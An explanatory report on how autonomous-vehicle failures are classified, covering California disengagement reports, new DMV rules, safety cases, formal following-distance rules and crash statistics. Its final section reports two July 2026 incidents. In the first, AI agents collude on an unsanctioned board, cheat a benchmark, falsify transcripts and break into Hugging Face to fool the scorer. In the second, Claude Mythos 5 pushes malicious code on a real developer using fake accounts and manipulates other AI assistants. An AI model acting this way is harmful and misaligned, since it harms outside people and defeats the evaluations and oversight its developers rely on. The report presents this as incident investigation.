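An earlier study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak used reports from September 2014 to November 2018. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) gives its breakdown as 35 percent planning, 26 percent hardware and software, 21 percent perception and 7 percent control. These percentages come from counting labelled reports, while the study's regression estimated which factors made the system more likely than a person to begin a disengagement. Later papers give conflicting accounts of who usually began them. Song and colleagues write that people began 25 percent of the disengagements, while Zhang and colleagues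 cite the same study as finding that people were more likely to begin one.

Control accounts for 7 percent of cases in that study and 25 percent in Zhang and colleagues', although the two studies cover overlapping years. Any changes to the cars after 2018 are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Differences in which cases the studies exclude and how they define the categories probably matter too.

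Ward started without fixed categories. One algorithm found ten topics in the 312 descriptions, based on which words occurred together, and a second grouped descriptions with similar mixes of topics into eight clusters. Ward then named each cluster by hand and counted how many of the 6,584 reports fell into it. The largest, "Safety Protocol Deviations", contained 3,566 reports, or 54 percent. Ward attributed 1,926 of these to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan.

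This method's weakness is that it groups texts by vocabulary, which varied by company. In Ward's word counts, "pedal" and "pressed" appear in only two clusters, both of which Ward named after navigation problems. Those words describe what a driver's foot did, and they may be the house style of one or two companies. The count of 1,926 wrong predictions has the same weakness, because it includes every repetition of a company's stock phrase. Ward does not break the total down by company.

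All these percentages describe test cars from 2014 to 2023, and the companies with the most test miles or the most repetitive forms influenced them most.

### Disengagements and crashes

If disengagements often came just before crashes, their causes would be good evidence about the causes of crashes. Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes reported in California from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or a disengagement before it. They coded each crash as a sequence of events. About 40 of the sequences (24 percent) included a disengagement, and in 68 percent of those a collision came next.

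The sample contains only crashes, so the 68 percent figure can't tell us how often disengagements end in a collision. It also doesn't show that the disengagements contributed to the crashes, because a driver who sees a collision coming will grab the wheel, and the disengagement may be a response to the danger.

Estimates of how often a disengagement leads to a crash are much lower, and some are probably still too high. Song and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues as finding that 23 percent of crashes involved a disengagement and 0.8 percent of disengagements led to a crash. According to Zhang and colleagues, that study covered 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements. Dividing the number of crashes by the number of disengagements gives 0.8 percent, so the figure seems to count every crash, including those with no disengagement. If only 23 percent of the 42 crashes involved a disengagement,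 the true share is nearer 0.2 percent.

The vast majority of disengagements therefore ended without a crash. That may be because the danger was slight or because the driver prevented a crash, and the reports don't show which. To find out, an engineer would have to replay each disengagement in simulation without the driver's intervention.

### Three entries under two schemes

The choice of categories can change who or what takes the blame. The table applies two of the schemes to three of the entries quoted above. Its labels are the closest fit to each scheme's definitions, not ones the researchers assigned.

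| Entry | Zhang and colleagues' categories | Ward's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: precautionary takeover or operator discretion | AV driver | Safety protocol deviations |
| Waymo: software discrepancy | System general | Adverse condition system failures |
| EasyMile: hazard detected, emergency stop | Environment | Perception and timing failures |

The first scheme attributes the Uber entry to a human factor, such as a driver who did not trust the car. Ward has no category for the driver, so the closest fit is the category for cars whose decisions depart from expected safe behaviour. Uber's wording supports neither label, because it does not show whether the car was doing anything wrong.

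Ward's category for the Waymo entry covers software failures, "particularly under specific conditions like adverse weather". An entry that doesn't mention weather would therefore add to a total that suggests cars perform poorly in bad weather.

The EasyMile vehicle may not have failed. If the hazard was real, the emergency stop was correct and the environment caused it, as the first scheme implies. If there was no hazard, perception failed, as the second implies. Neither scheme has a category for a system that worked properly, even though the reports could include correct emergency stops.

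The schemes also differ on prediction. Zhang and colleagues have no category for it, so they would probably classify the 1,926 wrong predictions that dominate Ward's results as planning failures. That is defensible, but it would mean a different team of engineers investigates them.

### Where a wrong specification would go

None of the three schemes has a category for a wrong specification. Zhang and colleagues' categories cover parts of the system, people and surroundings. The Boggs study counted "discrepancies", which implies a departure from some standard, but a car that follows a bad specification meets its standard.

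Suppose a test driver had taken over from a Waymo car that was about to pass a stopped school bus in autumn 2025. According to Waymo, the software prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus, as its developers had specified. Zhang and colleagues would probably have classified the takeover under planning, and Ward under safety protocol deviations. In either total, it would look the same as a takeover from a malfunctioning planner.

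In one of the examples Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate their coding, the description attributes the disengagement to a "planning discrepancy" in determining the car's speed. The researchers label it "planning", and the text alone gives them little basis for any other label. But the software may have miscalculated the speed, or the developers may have set the limit too high for that street.

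Ward's scheme comes closest to including specification failures, because it has a subcategory for "deviance from expected behavior". A specification failure can fit there if "expected" means what the test driver expected, but not if it means what the developers specified. Even under the first reading, the subcategory also includes every other kind of unwelcome behaviour.

Other specification failures never appear in the reports, because some bad rules produce driving that feels normal to the test driver. Test drivers take over when the car seems to be doing something dangerous, so they may not intervene when it rolls slowly through an empty junction or passes a school a little too fast. Even with perfect labels, the share of specification failures among disengagements would therefore be a poor guide to their share of all failures.

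### The case against the reports, and for them

The most common criticism was that companies had to judge for themselves when safety "required" a takeover, and could set different thresholds. Of two companies with identical cars, one might tell its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt and record 20 disengagements in 10,000 miles. The other might tell them to wait until they were sure a takeover was necessary, and record four over the same distance. The second company would look five times better, although its testing was more dangerous.

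That also creates a bad incentive. If journalists and investors rank companies by miles per disengagement, a company can improve its rank by encouraging test drivers to wait before taking over, even though their job is to prevent crashes.

Routes also differ, but the reports gave only broad types of road, and a mile on a quiet suburban street counted the same as a mile in central San Francisco. In Song and colleagues' figures for 2015 to 2019, Waymo had 15 crashes per million test miles and Cruise had 67, but Waymo tested mainly in Santa Clara County and Cruise in San Francisco, so the rates don't show how much of the gap was due to the software.

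The industry made the related argument to the DMV that drivers often disengage for routine reasons unconnected with any failure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts this argument and concludes that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text required companies to report only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies reported routine takeovers anyway, the DMV could have enforced or clarified the definition instead of ending the reports.

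Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* quotes the campaigner John Simpson in favour of keeping the disengagement reports, which he called "the only way the public can find out what's happening" in testing on public roads. He overstated this, because California also published crash reports, but those leave out the far more numerous failures that drivers caught in time.

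The descriptions could also be useful when the counts were not. Delphi, an early tester, reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles. That total is nearly meaningless as a score, but the reasons Delphi gave included construction zones, emergency vehicles and unexpected behaviour by other drivers, and construction zones were still causing Waymo recalls in 2026. Avride's internal disengagement records also contributed to NHTSA's investigation of its crashes. The objections about thresholds, routes and incentives are strong reasons not to rank companies by their totals, but weaker reasons to stop collecting descriptions. Better descriptions would have taken more work, and the companies writing them would still have had the most to lose.

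### What replaced them

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28. Companies that test with a driver must now report system failures every month, and those that test without one must report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Companies must also report mileage, hard braking and crashes, using the federal format for crashes. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), all of these requirements except the one for hard braking also apply to deployed cars.

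The requirements to report failures, immobilisations, mileage and braking began 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were announced, the requirements began on August 26, and the first monthly failure reports were due in mid-September.

The last full year of the old reporting system ended on November 30, 2025. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California that year, including 4.19 million in driverless testing. The driverless cars had no test driver to take over, which is a better argument for changing the reports than the one about routine takeovers. The mileage does not show which parts of the cars were failing.

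The California DMV's new failure reports have set categories for the cause: the type of software issue, the type of hardware issue, other road users' actions, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies and collisions. This makes the reports easier to count, but perception, prediction and planning can all fall under "software issue". The list also mixes failures with the conditions that exposed them. If a car does not recognise a construction zone, a company could choose either "software issue" or "construction", and only the first suggests that the car was at fault. Companies must also include a plain-language description, so the reports' usefulness will depend heavily on how candid companies are.

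The new regulations require companies to report every relevant failure that led a test driver to take over, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened otherwise. But they define a failure narrowly, as a malfunction, including degraded performance, that keeps the system from doing its share of the driving reliably "on a sustained basis". A car that correctly follows a bad rule has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. If a test driver took over to stop such a car from passing a school bus, the old regulations required the company to report the disengagement, because it was necessary for safety. Under the new ones, the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The change makes the DMV's data more relevant to capability failures but, apparently unintentionally, less likely to include specification failures.

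The braking reports rely less on companies' judgment. A company must report braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second if it cuts the car's speed by 3 m/s or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher. The company must give the type of object that triggered the braking, or enter "no recognized object", along with its distance and closing speed. Repeated hard braking for nothing recognisable would suggest a perception problem. Repeated late braking for correctly identified objects would point more towards prediction or planning. The 35 mph cutoff excludes many city streets, including the one in Santa Monica where a Waymo car hit a child. The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of each braking event when applying to change their driverless testing permits, because manual review would take too much work.

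Immobilisation reports have no field for the cause. They record how long the car was stopped, how it was moved, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks. For failures, collisions and police notices, the DMV can request data such as the car's speed, its braking and steering commands, and camera footage showing the objects it was tracking. This data is much closer to what an investigator needs, but companies have to supply it only when the DMV asks.

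Police notices may be the best remaining source on specification failures. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The officer does not have to know whether anything malfunctioned, so a car that passes a school bus because its developers ranked the rules wrongly can receive a notice just as easily as one that never detected the bus, if an officer sees it.

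## Safety cases for driverless cars

Investigators often cannot tell a capability failure from a specification failure because they do not know what the developers required of the car. They should be able to find those requirements in the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers write it before they release a car, so it also records why they expected the car to meet each requirement. The nuclear, aviation, rail and medical device industries also use safety cases, according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), which describes how the company builds its own for driverless trucks.

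### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi can safely carry passengers in Phoenix with no driver on board. Developers keep dividing this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as test results. They also give an argument for why the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

Here is how one branch might look for an imaginary robotaxi. The claim is that the car yields to pedestrians outside crosswalks. The argument is that it will do so if its rule for yielding is right and each stage of the software does its part in carrying out the rule. That requires four narrower claims:

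1. The rule covers every kind of crossing the car is likely to meet, including people who step out between parked cars. The evidence is traffic law, a hazard analysis, and recordings of people crossing mid-block in that city.
2. Perception detects and tracks a person anywhere on the road early enough for the car to stop, even when it is unsure what the object is. The evidence is a set of hand-labelled recordings, plus night tests on a track with dummies, including one pushing a bicycle.
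3. Prediction allows for a path across the car's lane, whether or not there is a crosswalk nearby. The evidence is a comparison between the software's predictions and what recorded pedestrians did next.
4. Given those predictions, planning slows the car in time. The evidence comes from simulation and track tests.

Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed on the third claim, because its software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. If Uber's engineers had needed evidence for such a claim, they could have found this problem from the design alone. Once the claim was written down, the problem would have been an unmet requirement, which is easier to notice before a crash than a missing one. Engineers can still overlook a requirement if nobody thinks to include it as a claim in the safety case, because nobody will then collect evidence for it.

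### UL 4600 and what an incident should trigger

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, is a safety case standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL explains that developers must argue they have done a robust enough combination of analysis, simulation, track testing and road testing, both for the first version of the vehicle and for each software update. The standard does not prescribe a number of test miles or a type of sensor. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the standard's long lists of prompts about what a safety case should address, which range from mandatory to recommended and include pitfalls to avoid.

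Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 leaves the developer to define what "safe" means and to show that the argument supports it. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard while holding their cars to different levels of safety.

UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking their claims against how the cars perform, using safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a camera's 1 percent miss rate for pedestrians is only a measurement until developers work out how many misses the other sensors can make up for and use that number as the threshold for a claim about detection.

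If the measurement crosses the threshold, Koopman and Kane treat the claim as false, and the developer has to update the safety argument. Carlson, in slides on the same subject, calls the claim only "potentially invalid". Carlson's wording is safer, because the developer may have chosen a bad threshold or the measurement may have crossed it by chance.

Luck matters most when a claim is about a rate. In an example from Koopman and Kane, a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, and a single incident does not refute the claim. Suppose the fleet has driven 10 million km. If its true rate is exactly the allowed rate, the chance of at least one incident is about 10 percent, so one incident is weak evidence against the claim. The chance of two or more is about 0.5 percent, so after a second incident the developer should stop believing the claim.

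After any incident, the developer should find the claims it contradicts, including narrow ones. A claim that a robotaxi stays stopped for a school bus might depend on three others: that the software recognises the bus's signals, that it ranks waiting above clearing the way, and that remote workers answer its questions correctly. By Waymo's account, the claim about ranking was false in autumn 2025, while a remote worker's wrong answer in January 2026 contradicted the third claim. A safety case laid out this way would have shown that repairing the ranking did nothing to support the claim about remote workers.

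The structure can also help classify a failure. If the broad claim was false and a claim about perception was also false, the failure was at least partly one of capability. If all the narrower claims were true and the car still behaved dangerously, the argument left something out, most likely a requirement.

### Unsafe commands with nothing broken

Developers need a way to find the claims they would otherwise leave out. One traditional approach is to list a system's functions and ask what happens if each one fails. Thomas (2024) points out in teaching slides that this does not help to identify functions that are missing or unsafe as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), set out in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), is a method for finding commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked. The pullover that Cruise's robotaxi made in San Francisco is a good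 example for trying out its four steps.

Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. An automotive example by Thomas (2020) lists death or serious injury, property damage, failure to complete the trip, and unhappy customers as losses. For the pullover, the relevant hazard is the car moving while a person is underneath it. Analysts then diagram what controls what. In a robotaxi, the driving software commands the brakes, steering and motor, the sensors send back information, and remote workers advise the software.

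The third step is to ask when each command would be unsafe. Thomas (2013) distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe, applied here to the command to pull over after a collision.

| How a command can be unsafe | "Pull over" after a collision |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when safety requires it | After a minor scrape, the car stays in a fast lane and another vehicle hits it |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The car pulls over with a person underneath |
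| The controller gives it too early or too late | The car pulls over before anyone has checked where the injured person is |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway out of its lane, or keeps going after something has begun to drag |

Finally, analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise. According to Thomas, accidents often happen because the controller has a wrong model of the process it controls. Cruise's software placed the woman beside the car when she was in front of it. Cruise's consultants found that nothing had broken, so an analysis limited to broken parts would have missed the danger. STPA would instead produce a constraint, such as that after touching a person, the car must not move until someone has confirmed where that person is.

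The example benefits from hindsight, since anyone who has read about the crash can fill in the second row. But Cruise's engineers could have asked "when would pulling over be dangerous?" in 2022, and that question leads fairly directly to the scenario of a person under the car. STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so developers need other evidence to decide which to address first.

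### A formula for following distance

Developers can write some requirements as mathematics, which makes a breach easier to prove. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such requirements called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It tries to make the legal duty of care precise, starting from five common-sense rules. One is to be careful where visibility is limited. Another is not to hit anyone from behind, for which RSS gives a minimum gap:

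*d* = *v*₁ *ρ* + ½ *a* *ρ*² + (*v*₁ + *a* *ρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

- *d* is the minimum safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, *d* is zero.
- *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car, and *v*₂ the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
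- *b* is the least the rear car will brake after it responds.
- *B* is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than *B* or reverses.

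Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The minimum gap then depends on how hard the developers assume the rear car will brake:

- If *b* is 5 m/s², *d* = 10 + 0.4 + 46.2 − 25, or about 31.6 metres.
- If *b* is 4 m/s², *d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43.2 metres.

Suppose a driverless car is 35 metres behind another car on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s². The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 metres. The driverless car is accelerating at 3 m/s² and keeps accelerating for the half second before it responds. It hits the other car at about 8 m/s (18 mph).

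If the car's developers set *b*, the braking they assumed it could achieve, to 5 m/s², the 35-metre gap was longer than required and the planner complied. The fault would then lie in the specification, which assumed the car could brake that hard on that road. If they set *b* to 4 m/s², the planner should have kept a gap of 43.2 metres, so following steadily at 35 metres was a planning breach, which makes it a capability failure. The crash is identical in both cases, so even an investigator who measured the gap, the speeds and the braking exactly would still need the value of *b* to classify the failure.

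Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should fix such values, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. The right values are not obvious. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the last term would vanish and the gap at *b* = 5 would grow to 56.6 metres. Setting every value that cautiously would prevent a normal flow of traffic. The formula takes the gap and the speeds as given, so a car whose perception misjudges them can crash even if its planner follows the rule.

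### How Waymo approves a release

Few of a driverless car's requirements can be specified as precisely as a following distance, so deciding whether the whole car is ready takes judgement. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study covering several companies, found that the companies weigh requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement together rather than apply a universal threshold. Waymo (2025) reported that the industry had no consensus on how to make the case for deployment.

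Waymo's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in automotive standards. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into three layers: the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance and maintenance. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release. These criteria also form the main branches of Waymo's safety case.

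| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, functional insufficiencies, wrong specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other road users' mistakes, compared with a model driver |
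| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
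| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Missing or poorly covered requirements |
| Field safety | New risks that appear after release |

At Waymo, the person in charge of each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as excluding a type of weather, capping the fleet's mileage, allowing more miles in one city than in another, or deploying the software in phases. Waymo safety specialists who did not develop the methods write the safety case, and another Waymo employee checks it for bias.

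The criteria explicitly cover specification failures, which the disengagement reports never did, but they did not prevent the failure at school buses. Waymo published them in May 2025, and the release that made its cars drive past stopped buses is dated August 20, so it presumably went through this process. Two of the criteria conflict at a school bus, since a car that waits obeys the rules of the road but may impede progress. The phased rollout did not reveal the problem either, since Waymo knows of no such event before the broad deployment.

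Nobody outside Waymo can tell how the August release scored against the company's targets, because Favarò and colleagues did not publish them. Their paper allows compliance to be measured either per mile or per encounter. A fault that appeared only at school buses would hardly have changed a per-mile figure, but measuring compliance per encounter with a bus would have shown it clearly if the tests included enough buses.

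### How Aurora closes a claim

Aurora's driverless trucks carry freight in Texas, where they started on the route between Dallas and Houston. The company keeps a separate safety case for each use. When a truck has a human operator in the cab, for example, the case includes claims about how Aurora trains and supervises operators. When there is no operator, those claims no longer apply, and Aurora has to support others in their place.

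Aurora turns its claims into testable requirements. If a test passes, Aurora adds the result to the evidence and closes the claim. If it fails, the company's Safety Review Board discusses the risk, which Aurora then eliminates, reduces or accepts. Investigators would want to see the accepted risks first. A crash caused by one would be a capability failure that the company had known about and chosen to accept, and blaming the software alone would leave out that choice.

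Aurora uses hard braking as one of its safety performance indicators. A single hard stop may be right, but a rising rate prompts the company to look for a cause. Its system also immobilises a truck that has stopped after a collision, which Cruise had not specified. Aurora programs some traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, into the planner as fixed limits, and the software learns from expert drivers how to drive within them. A truck that ran a red light would therefore have broken a written rule, but if it merged too aggressively, investigators might have to look for the specification in the training data.

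In June 2026 the consultancy Edge Case announced that it had spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case and found it well structured and actively maintained. It reviewed the structure of the whole case and chose for itself which claims to examine in detail. This is more outside scrutiny than most developers have accepted, but Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case states that Urmson does not choose projects or influence reports. The announcement does not list any weaknesses the auditors found.

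### Whether a low average is enough

Developers' strongest evidence is their crash statistics. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It also reported that, in five metropolitan areas, they had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82 percent reduction implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected under the human benchmark. With this many crashes, chance could shift the 82 percent by only a few points, so the reliability of the result depends mainly on whether the benchmark is fair.

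*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found similar results for an earlier period. The researchers covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers could not assess other companies, which do not publish their mileage. The method required many judgements about which crashes people would report, but only very large errors would erase a gap of this size.

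Koopman has argued for years that such averages do not establish that a car is acceptably safe. One of his objections is that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," as he told The New Republic for *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The article puts US traffic deaths at 36,640 in a year. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so that is roughly one death per 90 million miles, or about three over the 270 million miles Waymo has driven. A fleet with the same death rate as average drivers would have about a 20 percent chance of recording no more than one death over that distance, and a fleet with half that rate would be almost as likely to record three or more. Koopman is therefore right that the data on deaths are too limited, although a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes makes it likely that deaths are down too.

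Koopman also doubts the comparisons with human drivers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, he urged caution because human crash rates vary widely with circumstances, companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, and any software update may invalidate the earlier record. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Miller (2026) describes a report by Impact NYC that found more serious crashes per mile for Waymo than for New York's for-hire cars, a finding that Miller rejects.

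It is hard to show through mileage alone that a driverless car is still safe after a software update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that demonstrating a rate of one fatal error per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that a change to the planning software would mean starting again. That distance is more than 100 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo instead combines road data with simulated collisions for each new release. This is reasonable, but simulation can reveal a new fault only if it includes the situation that exposes it.

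Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that total risk can fall while some people's risk rises. If driverless cars cut a city's traffic deaths from 100 to 50 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30, pedestrians would have good reason to object. Waymo, however, reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists. The benefit varies by city, as IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen also note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district, though it also has some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency services.

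An average can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's figures run to June 2026, so they include the months when its cars were passing stopped school buses and entering freeway construction zones, but the reported cases added nothing to the injury count because nobody was hurt. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman compares the absence of unreasonable risk to food that is merely not poisonous, which is a lower standard than edible. On this view, a car that drives past children getting off a bus is unacceptable however well it does elsewhere, just as a human driver who did the same would be, even with an otherwise spotless record.

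Favarò and colleagues call the choice between averages and individual behaviour a false one and say Waymo uses both. Their criteria do include both, so the disagreement is over what to do when the two conflict. At Waymo, no criterion automatically overrides the rest, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Koopman thinks some behaviours should be disqualifying. He has also written that people will judge robotaxis incident by incident because "this is what society will demand in practice", though he concedes that this may not be the best policy on purely utilitarian grounds.

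Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human-driven cars. If the company grounded its fleet and people drove 10 million miles in ordinary cars instead, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. This is a strong utilitarian argument against taking every car off the road over one defect, but a much weaker one against a narrow restriction like the one Austin's school district requested, which would have preserved most of the benefit.

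## How two AI agent incidents of July 2026 were investigated

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during two tests of their hacking skills. In one test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In the other, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. In both tests, an agent had to prove it had broken into an assigned target by retrieving a piece of data called a flag.

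As with cars, investigators had to work out whether the agents could not tell that these victims were off limits or whether the tests had specified the wrong task. They also had evidence that a car crash never provides, because these models write out their reasoning as they work. The transcript of a run contains this reasoning, called the chain of thought, alongside the agent's commands and their results.

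### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, each of the benchmark's 869 tasks names a program and one real vulnerability, which the agent must use to take control of the program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

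Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability in their task did not let anyone take over the program. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag illegitimately. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

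METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research. Over six days they studied about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack. In a summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that it accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. OpenAI wrote its own report and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings.

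The investigators inferred motive from what agents wrote when they joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn about the scorer. Others hoped to find solutions to their tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure and credentials. METR found that the agents joined because they thought the board's research into cheating would be useful and because they were inclined to help their peers. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the attack, since METR also found that the agents recognised it as out of scope and unethical, and over 90 percent of the 533 agents already well established on the board took part.

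The transcripts are not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent, an agent falsified the record of what it ran. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed some that were harder to detect. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read them. That makes the chains of thought more credible as evidence of motive, but investigators have nothing independent to compare them with. By contrast, recorded data could contradict the Ford driver in San Antonio when he said he had been watching the road.

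There were also problems with the AI analysts' work. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code with an innocuous description. A second AI then suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. METR found no specific evidence that either had done this intentionally. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong drew attention to a footnote about this agent.

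METR could not run the main model, an internal prototype that OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the attack. It therefore could not test whether the model would still attack if one element of the situation changed. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the safeguards had worked. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13, but both were outside the investigation's scope.

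Some LessWrong commenters argued that the investigation was not independent at all, because OpenAI controlled access and could redact non-public information. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. The report is hard to dismiss because it contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. Its narrow scope is a bigger problem, because it left out the training and safeguards that investigators would need to examine to explain why the agents behaved this way.

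### The attack on a software maintainer

On July 28, UK AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to the agency's *Incident Report*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

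In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network but could not get in. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and found one by a real developer unconnected to the test. It then submitted a malicious change to the project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. The maintainer did not accept the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

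AISI investigated its own test, Anthropic investigated its own model, and they shared their findings. A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts. AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

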